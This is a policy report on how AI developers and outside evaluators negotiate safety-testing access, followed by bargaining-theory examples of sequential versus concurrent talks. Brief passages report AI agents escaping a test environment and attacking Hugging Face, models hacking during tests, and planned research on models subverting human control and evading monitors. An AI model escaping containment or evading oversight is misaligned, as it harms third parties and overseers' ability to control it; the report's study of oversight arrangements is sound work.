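# Does the order of negotiations change the terms on which AI developers share safety-testing access?

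## What is negotiated, and what do "one at a time" and "all at once" mean?

Testing access is permission for an outside party to test an AI developer's model for safety, together with the conditions on that permission. The outside party may be a government body (such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI), an independent evaluator (such as the non-profits METR and Apollo Research), or a rival developer. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and bring in independent methods and extra expertise.

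Access of this kind still depends largely on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). Developers and testers therefore negotiate the details, mostly one developer with one tester. Both have something to gain. Outsiders may find a danger that the developer's own staff missed, and governments and customers have more reason to believe a safety claim that someone else has checked. But the developer gives up staff time and risks leaks of trade secrets, while the tester needs enough access to reach conclusions it can defend.

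### The terms

The parties first have to settle which models the tester may examine. A developer can offer a model that the public already uses, one it has not yet released, or one it keeps for its own staff. They must also agree on how much of the model's internals the tester may see. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the tester can see everything inside the model, including the weights (the numbers that training has adjusted), and can train the model further. Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model separately, since a tester with deep technical access may still know little about the training data or the developer's own test results. This report uses "depth of access" to cover models, safeguards,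 internal data and length of testing together.

Whether safeguards stay on during a test is a separate term of the negotiation. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. A test with these safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could obtain. Turning them off brings the test closer to measuring what the model can do, which tells the tester more about the worst case but also gives the tester a more dangerous system. The two sides also need to agree on how the test is set up. In *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Axios quoted a person familiar with the matter, who explained that the test environment had internet access and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run.

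Testers often have little time before release. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from no access before release to more than 20 business days, and note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More days let a tester repeat and fix its experiments, but they take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a launch. Access can also be independent of releases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses evaluators who work inside a developer's offices with access like an employee's, for a fixed period, until they have answered agreed questions, or continuously.

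Two further terms govern what information the tester may keep and publish. Data retention rules determine which notes and records the tester may copy and when it must delete them. Publication rights range from complete silence, through a bare statement that a review took place, to a detailed report. The parties may also negotiate whether the developer can black out passages, and on what grounds. Charnock and colleagues add protection from lawsuits for good-faith testing, and safeguards for the tester's independence, such as a waiting period before an evaluator may take a job with a developer it has assessed. These terms trade off against one another. For instance, a developer may be willing to show an evaluator more on its own premises if the evaluator cannot take copies offsite.

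Reciprocity arises mainly between developers, because an evaluator usually has no model of its own to offer. OpenAI (2025) described a pilot in which it and Anthropic each tested the other's publicly released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results.

### Who negotiates with whom

Bargaining theory covers the effects of order most fully for cases where one party negotiates separately with each of several others. Economists, including Münster and Reisinger (2026) in *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, call the first party the principal and the others its agents. This report calls them the central party and its partners. Negotiations over testing access follow this pattern in three versions, each with a different central party.

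When one developer seeks testing agreements with several rivals, that developer is the central party and the rivals are its partners. For example, OpenAI was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The distinction is less clear if the rivals also negotiate with each other, because each developer is then the central party in its own set of talks.

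An evaluator or government institute that seeks access from several developers is the central party. CAISI, the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research have all tested models from more than one company.

The developer can also be the central party in these agreements, with the evaluators as its partners, as when it deals with CAISI, the UK institute and METR over one new model. What one evaluator obtains may then matter to another evaluator or to the government behind it. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the UK institute before release, then withdrew the request in October 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

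A single agreement, say between METR and OpenAI, can belong both to METR's series of talks with developers and to OpenAI's series of talks with evaluators. So any claim about order has to specify whose series it concerns.

### How two parties divide a gain

Most of this theory predicts the terms of any one deal using a rule from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much two people should each expect to get when both can gain by cooperating. He assumed that both are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. From a few conditions on what counts as a reasonable settlement, such as that no other outcome would be better for both sides, he proved that they will choose the outcome with the largest product of their two gains. Each party's gain is measured from its disagreement payoff, which is what it has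 if these particular talks fail.

Suppose a deal is worth 10 in total to the central party and one partner. If the talks fail, the central party gets 2 and the partner gets 0, so agreement creates a gain of 10 − 2 − 0 = 8. With equal power, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of that gain, so the central party ends with 2 + 4 = 6 and the partner with 0 + 4 = 4. The product of their gains is 4 × 4 = 16. Dividing the 10 into 7 and 3, or 5 and 5, would give a product of 15.

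Equal skill is a strong assumption, and later economists dropped it. In the general form of the rule, which Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, set out, each party's gain carries a weight. For two parties who can divide the value freely, the weights work as shares of the gain. If *p* is the partner's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, then:

central party's payoff = its disagreement payoff + (1 − *p*) × gain from agreeing

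With *p* = 0.8, the central party gets 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6, and the partner gets the remaining 6.4. Münster and Reisinger also interpret *p* as the probability that the partner, rather than the central party, is picked to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The central party gets only 2 if the partner makes the offer and all 10 if it makes the offer itself, so its average is again 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. Differences in bargaining power can be large in practice. Münster and Reisinger cite work on medical devices in which hospitals' bargaining ability accounts for almost 80% of the variation in the prices they pay.

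The disagreement payoff matters as much as power does. If the central party's disagreement payoff rises from 2 to 4 and nothing else changes, then with equal power it gets 7 instead of 6, although the deal is worth no more than before. When the central party negotiates with several partners, part of what it has if one deal fails comes from its other deals, so the order of negotiations can affect the terms.

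The arithmetic also assumes that the parties can make transfers, meaning payments in money or something equivalent. Without transfers, they can only trade concessions, and even equally skilled bargainers may gain unequal amounts. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions such as a book, a ball and a pen. The best exchange under the rule gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, each measured on his own scale. If they can also use money, and value it in the same way, each makes the same money profit.

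### One at a time, all at once, and one shared text

In sequential bargaining, the central party settles with one partner before turning to the next. The European Commission bought Covid-19 vaccines this way in 2020. According to Münster and Reisinger, it reached agreements with AstraZeneca in August, Johnson & Johnson in October and Moderna in late November, and announced the number of doses after each deal.

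In concurrent bargaining, which economists also call simultaneous bargaining, the central party holds separate two-party talks with all its partners at the same time. This usually requires several negotiators. Each partner still has its own agreement, and the terms may differ between agreements.

"All at once" can also describe a third procedure, multilateral negotiation, in which all the parties bargain over a single text and sign it together. The White House accord of September 2026 is such a text. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one document of voluntary commitments signed by six companies. In December the same six agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. This step requires two-party talks, since each company still has to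 settle with its auditor what the auditor may see.

The table compares the three procedures in their simplest textbook form.

| Procedure | Agreements | What a partner knows of the other deals | If one partner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One per partner | A later partner sees the earlier deals; an earlier partner must predict the later ones | The central party moves on, and the next partner knows about the refusal |
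| Concurrent | One per partner | Each partner must predict all the others | The other talks carry on without knowledge of the refusal |
| Multilateral, with unanimity | One for everybody | Everyone sees the whole text | Nobody has a deal |

Nash's rule also applies when all parties negotiate together. Vohra and Ray explain that one subtracts each party's disagreement payoff from its payoff under a deal, then chooses the deal that maximises the product of these gains. Their own work concerns the possibility that a group of participants may leave and make a deal among themselves, which does not arise in two-party talks. Competition law can also prohibit joint talks. Münster and Reisinger note that joint talks with the vaccine makers would have been illegal because the makers compete with one another.

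The distinction between sequential and concurrent bargaining depends on whether the first deal was fixed, and whether the second partner knew its terms, while the second partner was still bargaining. Signature dates are a poor guide to this. Two agreements announced on the same morning may have been negotiated sequentially if one was already firm when talks on the other began, and agreements signed months apart may come from concurrent talks, one of which took longer.

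Calling the first agreement "fixed" assumes that neither side can reopen or leave it. Under a non-binding contract, either side can do so until the contract is carried out. In *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts*, Stole and Zwiebel (1993) consider employment, where a worker can quit, a firm can dismiss the worker, and either can ask for new wage talks at any time before production starts. If the first testing agreement is as easy to reopen or leave, it may matter much less that it came first.

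Deals can also have externalities, which are effects on people who are not party to them. An externality is positive if it helps those people and negative if it harms them. Charnock and colleagues mention a negative one, which is that an evaluator reviewing several developers could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another.

"Order" here covers two choices: whether the central party bargains with its partners one at a time or all at once and, if one at a time, which partner comes first. With two partners, that makes three possible procedures. The question is whether changing only the order changes the terms the parties agree to. Answering it requires holding everything else fixed, including who the parties are, how much each values every possible set of terms, how much bargaining power each has and what each would have if nobody signed anything. In practice, a tester may get less from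 its second developer than from its first because the second negotiates harder or has a more sensitive model.

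## Which testing-access agreements have AI developers made?

Most public information about testing access comes from announcements, summaries and news reports rather than the contracts themselves. These sources usually identify the parties and some of the terms, but they contain much less on whether a court could enforce an agreement and almost nothing on whether one party was negotiating with someone else at the same time.

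### Government institutes

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and since renamed CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as the first of their kind between the US government and industry. Each company had its own memorandum of understanding, which records how the two parties intend to work together. The institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The parties also planned joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to each company.

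The announcement has no details on how long before release the institute would get a model, whether safeguards would be off, what the institute could publish, or whether the agreements are legally binding. Memoranda of this kind often record intentions rather than enforceable duties, but some are binding. The announcement gives one description for both companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic accepted identical terms. The shared announcement date also does not show how the negotiations proceeded.

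Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director, called the agreements "just the start". If a later developer got better terms, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a reason to ask for the same. The announcement does not mention a right to reopen the agreements or an expiry date.

OpenAI gave the US and UK institutes a limited period to test its o1 model before releasing it on 5 December 2024, according to NIST. The institutes ran separate tests designed to complement each other and gave OpenAI their findings before the release. They published the exercise as a joint one, but OpenAI may have negotiated access with them together or agreed terms with each separately.

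More outside organizations tested o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the testers in its answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). The testers received early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) as well as the versions that were candidates for launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* traces the company's use of outside testers back to GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated outside assessments of abilities including long stretches of autonomous work, deception, the planning of laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. Coordinating tests is not the same as negotiating access, and the order in which OpenAI agreed terms with these testers is unknown.

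Another government can also change what a developer is willing to offer. The Trump administration reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute before release, when a tester's findings can still affect the launch. The evidence for the request and its withdrawal in October 2026 is a Telegraph report of 11 October, which Reuters relayed and The Straits Times carried. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The report describes a request rather than a legal ban, and its withdrawal left developers free to give the UK institute early access without obliging them to do so.

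### Rival developers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety evaluations on the other's models. This is the clearest completed case of testing between rivals. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August.

The two companies gave each other modest access. OpenAI ran all its tests of the Claude models over a public API, the interface through which outside programmers send requests to a model. The companies relaxed only safeguards that were outside the models and would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons between the two companies' models, partly because each company had more access to its own systems and knew them better.

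OpenAI and Anthropic published their reports on each other's models on 27 August 2025. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for hallucination (confident false statements). Anthropic raised concerns about the possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. So each company could publish at least some unfavourable findings about its rival's products. It is unknown whether either company had a right to review the other's report in advance, or whether a binding contract governed the exercise.

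Earlier that month, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools. According to Engadget, OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. The alleged breach concerned product development, not the safety tests. But OpenAI had tested Claude through a public interface, and a developer that tests a rival's model through its ordinary commercial service can lose access over an unrelated dispute, unless the two have agreed otherwise.

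OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed on a firmer arrangement for mutual testing, according to The Information's September 2026 report *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The report placed this in the recent past, apparently before the cybersecurity incidents that led OpenAI to rethink its safety strategies. Secondhand accounts, which are weaker evidence than the contract would be, describe the draft as legally binding, with a clause on data retention. They do not specify which models the deal covered, how long either company could keep the other's data, or what either could publish.

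Data retention is a likely point of dispute between rivals, because a company that keeps long transcripts of a competitor's model could study them for commercial purposes or train its own models on them. After the accusation of August 2025, Anthropic in particular had reason to want limits on what OpenAI could keep, although no public account confirms that this led to the clause. There is no public sign that the companies had signed the deal by early December 2026.

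OpenAI's other statement that September was about cooperation in general. Chris Lehane, its global policy chief, told reporters on 15 September that OpenAI had been engaging with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, Claims Journal reported. He mentioned no agreement to test one another's models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment, so the account comes only from OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the three companies were meeting together or OpenAI was talking to each separately.

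Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with the other two on safety. Two US senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, had nonetheless proposed a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about certain dangers, including loss of control over AI systems and cyber or biological threats. If rivals had considered joint talks legally risky, they would have had a reason to negotiate in pairs unrelated to getting better terms.

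### Independent evaluators

METR, an evaluator, was the central party in an early 2026 exercise in which several developers gave it access. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). The developers also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how they used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR sent each participant a private report, the participants approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Because the exercise had a common design, the developers supplied broadly the same kinds of material, but the design does not show whether METR recruited them one by one or whether any of them knew what the others had accepted.

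METR's next large piece of work for OpenAI was investigating a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events fell within that week, but the investigators had no mandate to examine what happened before or after it, and such a limit can constrain an evaluator as much as a limit on which systems it may open. The two organisations published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account.

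Redaction rights can also matter a great deal. In November 2026, METR used internal data from Anthropic to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR explained in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public could read METR's conclusion but could not check much of the evidence for it.

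By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised outsiders much deeper access. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it would set up a programme of embedded evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" to internal systems (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix what assessors found before they published it (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). So OpenAI had stated a general position on publication almost two months before it announced its agreements with particular evaluators.

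### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced embedded assessments with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of AI models). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives one set of protocols for all four, covering the scope of the work, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The individual arrangements still differ considerably.

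Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Starting in early December, its staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They may read raw chains of thought, selected tests of the models' alignment, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. They may also run some of their own tests. They can request more access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

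OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace, but Transluce and its staff accept no payment. OpenAI must approve the embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee is meant to be independent of management, but the procedure Transluce describes has no arbitrator from outside OpenAI and its foundation.

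Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Access to an unreleased model is among the main things Transluce gained, but it may not publish results on internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings.

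Six Apollo Research staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred when OpenAI's staff used the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, records of training and monitoring, and conversations with researchers.

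Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learned from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

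Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI. Its researchers will analyse the internals of models to help monitor and debug training, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience. Goodfire also plans to publish findings during the work, but what OpenAI may remove from them is unknown. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a point in favour of Goodfire's motives.

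Some of METR's terms may still have been open when OpenAI announced the programme. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI signed agreements with all four assessors on 16 November, but in the passages he quotes, OpenAI says only that it "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR, and that it and METR have "preliminarily agreed" on one of them, a test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. The other would be a search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR would set its own priorities within that run, with access to checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring data.

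Several safety researchers think these arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The researchers' main point is hard to dispute, since Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

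At least some of these terms appear to be binding. Transluce describes an agreement that, like a contract, gives OpenAI rights and prevents Transluce from publishing certain results, but it does not explain what would happen if the agreement were broken. The arrangement is also provisional, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 and have not settled its details.

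The order of the talks is harder to reconstruct. Transluce announced its agreement on 13 November, three days before OpenAI presented all four assessors, so at least one deal was in place before the joint announcement. Another assessor may still have settled before Transluce. The order cannot be inferred from the shared protocols either, because OpenAI could have drafted them before talking to anyone or copied them from the first agreement into the later ones.

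### The White House accord and the auditors

Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The accord contained four commitments but no dates, according to Stan. The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

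By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. These pledges remain voluntary. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep its promise to hire one without an audit taking place soon.

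Companies that had no auditor by early December would have had to find one and negotiate its access within the same four weeks, perhaps with the same few evaluators. OpenAI may have been further along, since Mowshowitz reports that it presented its embedded assessments as part of how it meets the accord. It is not known whether Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR or Transluce will count as OpenAI's external auditor.

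### The agreements by date

The table includes the unsigned draft between OpenAI and Anthropic and the general safety talks of September 2026, because both are relevant to what rivals have been willing to agree to. It omits any agreements the US institute made with other developers after August 2024 and any later revisions to its first two agreements.

| Date | Parties | Known terms | Does it bind? | Talks one after another or together? |
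|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 | US institute with OpenAI, and with Anthropic | Major new models before and after release; joint research; safety feedback | Unknown; two memoranda of understanding | Unknown; announced together |
| By December 2024 | OpenAI with the US and UK institutes | Limited time with o1 before release; findings go to OpenAI first | Unknown | Unknown; tests coordinated |
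| 2025 | OpenAI with both institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs | Early checkpoints and launch candidates of o3 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Summer 2025; results 27 August | OpenAI and Anthropic | Released models; some external safeguards relaxed; both publish | Unknown | One pair; any parallel talks unknown |
| February–March 2026 | METR with several developers | Best internal models; raw chains of thought; developers approve disclosures | Unknown | Unknown; one common exercise |
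| Report on 26 August 2026 | OpenAI with METR and Redwood Research | Analysis of the Hugging Face attack, limited to 7–13 July | Unknown | Unknown; one joint report |
| Reported September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Mutual testing; a data-retention clause, by secondhand accounts | Reportedly would have; no sign that it was signed | One pair; any parallel talks unknown |
| September 2026 | OpenAI with Anthropic and Google DeepMind | General work on safety; no testing terms known | No agreement known | Under way in the same weeks; joint or separate unknown |
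| September 2026 | Six companies and the White House | Four commitments without dates | No, voluntary | Together, on one text |
| Announced 13 November 2026 | OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; at least one internal-only model; no public results on internal-only models | Apparently; penalties unknown | Unknown |
| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six staff for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions | Apparently; penalties unknown | Unknown; announced with the other assessors |
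| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of model internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication | Unknown | Unknown; announced with the other assessors |
| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI and METR | Two planned assessments; publication terms unknown | Unknown; one only preliminarily agreed | Unknown; announced with the other assessors |
| 3 December 2026 | The six signatories of the accord | Hire an external auditor by 31 December; auditors' access unknown | No, voluntary | Dates set together; talks with auditors unknown |

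## Why can bargaining one at a time give different terms from bargaining all at once?

The order of negotiations can change the terms because it can change the central party's fallback, which is the payoff it gets if one set of talks fails. If talks run one at a time and the first partner refuses, the central party can bargain afresh with the second, and the price they agree will reflect the refusal. In the standard model of simultaneous talks, each deal goes ahead on the expected terms whatever happens in the other. A refusal can therefore hurt the central party more under one procedure than under the other, which affects the terms it can get.

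For simplicity, the examples below assume that deals are binding, the parties can make transfers, everyone knows what each deal is worth, and each pair splits its gain equally. They also assume that each partner loses nothing by signing, gets nothing without a deal, and doesn't care whether the other partner signs. That last assumption is a strong one for rival developers.

### When the second deal adds less than the first

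Suppose an evaluator is the central party and two developers, A and B, are its partners. Access to one developer's models is worth 10 to the evaluator, and access to both is worth 16. The second deal adds only 6, perhaps because the developers train their models in similar ways and the tests find many of the same problems. Economists call such deals substitutes because each is worth less when the other is in place. The evaluator could offer free testing work in exchange for access, for example.

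In concurrent talks, the evaluator and A both expect B to sign. A's signature raises the evaluator's total from 10 to 16, so they split the gain of 6 evenly and A gets 3. B is in the same position and also gets 3. The evaluator keeps 16 − 3 − 3 = 10.

Economists find the result of sequential talks by backward induction, which means solving the last negotiation first and working backward. Suppose the evaluator talks to A first.

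1. If A has signed, B's deal adds 16 − 10 = 6, so B gets 3.
2. If A has refused, B's deal is the only one left and adds 10. B gets 5 and the evaluator gets 5.
3. A and the evaluator can foresee both outcomes. With A's signature, the evaluator will have 16 − 3 = 13 before it pays A. Without it, the evaluator will have 5. They have 8 to divide, so A gets 4.

The evaluator ends with 13 − 4 = 9, which is 1 less than in concurrent talks. A gets 1 more, and B gets 3 under both procedures.

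If A signs, the evaluator has 13 before paying A under either procedure, so the difference in A's price comes entirely from what would happen if A refused. In concurrent talks, B would still accept 3, leaving the evaluator with 10 − 3 = 7. In sequential talks, B would be the evaluator's last chance of a deal and could get 5, leaving the evaluator with 5. A never refuses under either procedure, but what the evaluator would lose if A refused still determines A's price.

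### When the deals need each other

Now suppose one deal is worth 6 and both together are still worth 16. The second deal adds 10, more than the first, which makes the deals complements. An evaluator that wants to compare developers' safety practices might value access this way, because it can't compare much with access to only one developer.

In concurrent talks, each partner's signature adds 10, so each partner gets 5 and the evaluator keeps 6 of the total 16. In sequential talks, B still gets 5 if A has signed. If A has refused, a deal with B is worth only 6, and the evaluator gets 3 of it. When the evaluator bargains with A, it therefore expects 16 − 5 = 11 if A signs, before A's share is deducted, and 3 if A refuses. They split the gain of 8 equally, so A gets 4 and the evaluator ends with 7.

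The partner that goes first, A, is now at a disadvantage. If A refused, B's access would be less valuable, so B could charge less for it. In concurrent talks, B would still take 5 if A refused, leaving the evaluator with only 1. In sequential talks, the evaluator would be left with 3, so it pays A less.

If one deal is worth 8 and both together are worth 16, each deal adds 8 whether or not the other exists. A and B each get 4 in every case, so the order makes no difference.

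| Value of one deal, and of both | At once: each partner | At once: central party | One at a time: first partner | One at a time: second partner | One at a time: central party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 16 (substitutes) | 3 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 8 and 16 (independent) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 and 16 (complements) | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Under these assumptions, a central party should prefer concurrent talks when its partners are substitutes and sequential talks when they are complements. The choice doesn't affect the second partner, because its deal adds the same amount either way.

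The size of the effect depends on bargaining power as well. If each partner gets a share *p* of the gain instead of half, moving from concurrent to sequential talks changes the first partner's payoff by:

*p*² × (what one deal is worth alone − what it adds to the other deal)

In the example with 10 and 16, the bracket is 10 − 6 = 4. With equal power, the first partner gains 0.25 × 4 = 1, as above. With *p* = 0.8, it gains 0.64 × 4 = 2.56. The share *p* is squared because B gets a share *p* of the extra value its deal has if A refuses, and A then gets a share *p* of the resulting reduction in the central party's fallback. If the central party has nearly all the power, partners get little under either procedure and the order hardly matters.

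### More partners, and partners who join forces

*Bargaining-based Mobile Data Offloading* (Gao, Iosifidis and colleagues, 2014) extends this reasoning to any number of partners. In its model, a mobile phone operator with a crowded network negotiates with each of several owners of Wi-Fi access points over how much traffic the owner will carry and what the operator will pay. Each pair divides its gain equally. Relieving a crowded network helps most at the start, so each further owner adds less than the one before, which makes the owners substitutes. The amount of traffic each owner carries is the same whether the operator bargains with them one at a time or all at once, so the order affects only the payments.

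The last owner in a sequence gets half of what its deal adds to all the others. An earlier owner gets half of the average amount its deal adds, which Gao and colleagues calculate as if each later owner had a 50% chance of signing, although every owner does sign. The 50% comes from the equal division of gains. The operator keeps half of what a later deal adds, so its expected payoff is halfway between having that deal and not having it. In the example with 10 and 16, A's deal adds 6 if B signs and 10 if B does not. The average is 8, and A gets half of that, or 4.

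Since the owners are substitutes, a deal with one looks more valuable when some of the others might not sign. Owners who bargain earlier get more because more of the others have yet to bargain. In concurrent talks, every owner bargains as if all the others had signed, so each gets only what it would have got by bargaining last.

In slides on the same model, Gao and colleagues worked through a case with four identical owners. In sequential talks, the owners get about 11.6%, 9.4%, 7.9% and 6.9% of the joint value, from first to last, and the operator keeps about 64%. In concurrent talks, each owner gets 6.9% and the operator keeps about 72%. In a simulation with ten identical owners, the operator kept around 68% in sequential talks and 75% in concurrent talks.

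The order of talks in this model affects the owners' payoffs but not the operator's. Suppose that a deal with A alone is worth 10, a deal with B alone is worth 8, and deals with both are worth 16. If A goes first, A gets 4.5 and B gets 3. If B goes first, B gets 3.5 and A gets 4. The operator gets 8.5 in both cases. Gao and colleagues proved in general that the operator's payoff in sequential talks is the average joint value over every possible combination of signers and non-signers, which is the same for every sequence. Here it is (0 + 10 + 8 + 16) ÷ 4 = 8.5.

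Owners can also form a group that signs or refuses as one. This helps them because losing several substitutes at once hurts the operator more than losing each of them while the rest remain. If the second and third of the four owners join forces in sequential talks, their combined share rises from about 17.3% to 18.7%. The first owner, though outside the group, also gains, from 11.6% to 12.5%, because if it refused, the operator would have a poorer fallback and face a stronger opponent. The fourth owner's share does not change. In concurrent talks, a group helps only its own members, because everyone outside it already assumes that all the other deals will go through. If all the owners form a single group, the negotiation has only two parties, and the operator gets half of the joint value under either procedure.

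Bargaining as a group helps the partners only if they are substitutes. In the example with 10 and 16, A and B would get 8 as a group, compared with 7 in sequential talks and 6 in concurrent talks. With complements worth 6 and 16, they would also get 8 as a group, but they would get 9 in sequential talks and 10 in concurrent talks. When they bargain separately, each can claim a share of the value it adds to the other's deal, whereas a group can claim a share of the total only once. Several developers negotiating with an evaluator that needed all of them would therefore do worse by bargaining as a group.

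### A partner who never signs

In the examples so far, every partner gets a deal. *Cooperative Wi-Fi Deployment* (Yu, Cheung and Huang, 2015) studies an operator that has to pay to install Wi-Fi at each venue, such as a café or shopping mall. Because of this expense, some deals are not worth making once others are in place.

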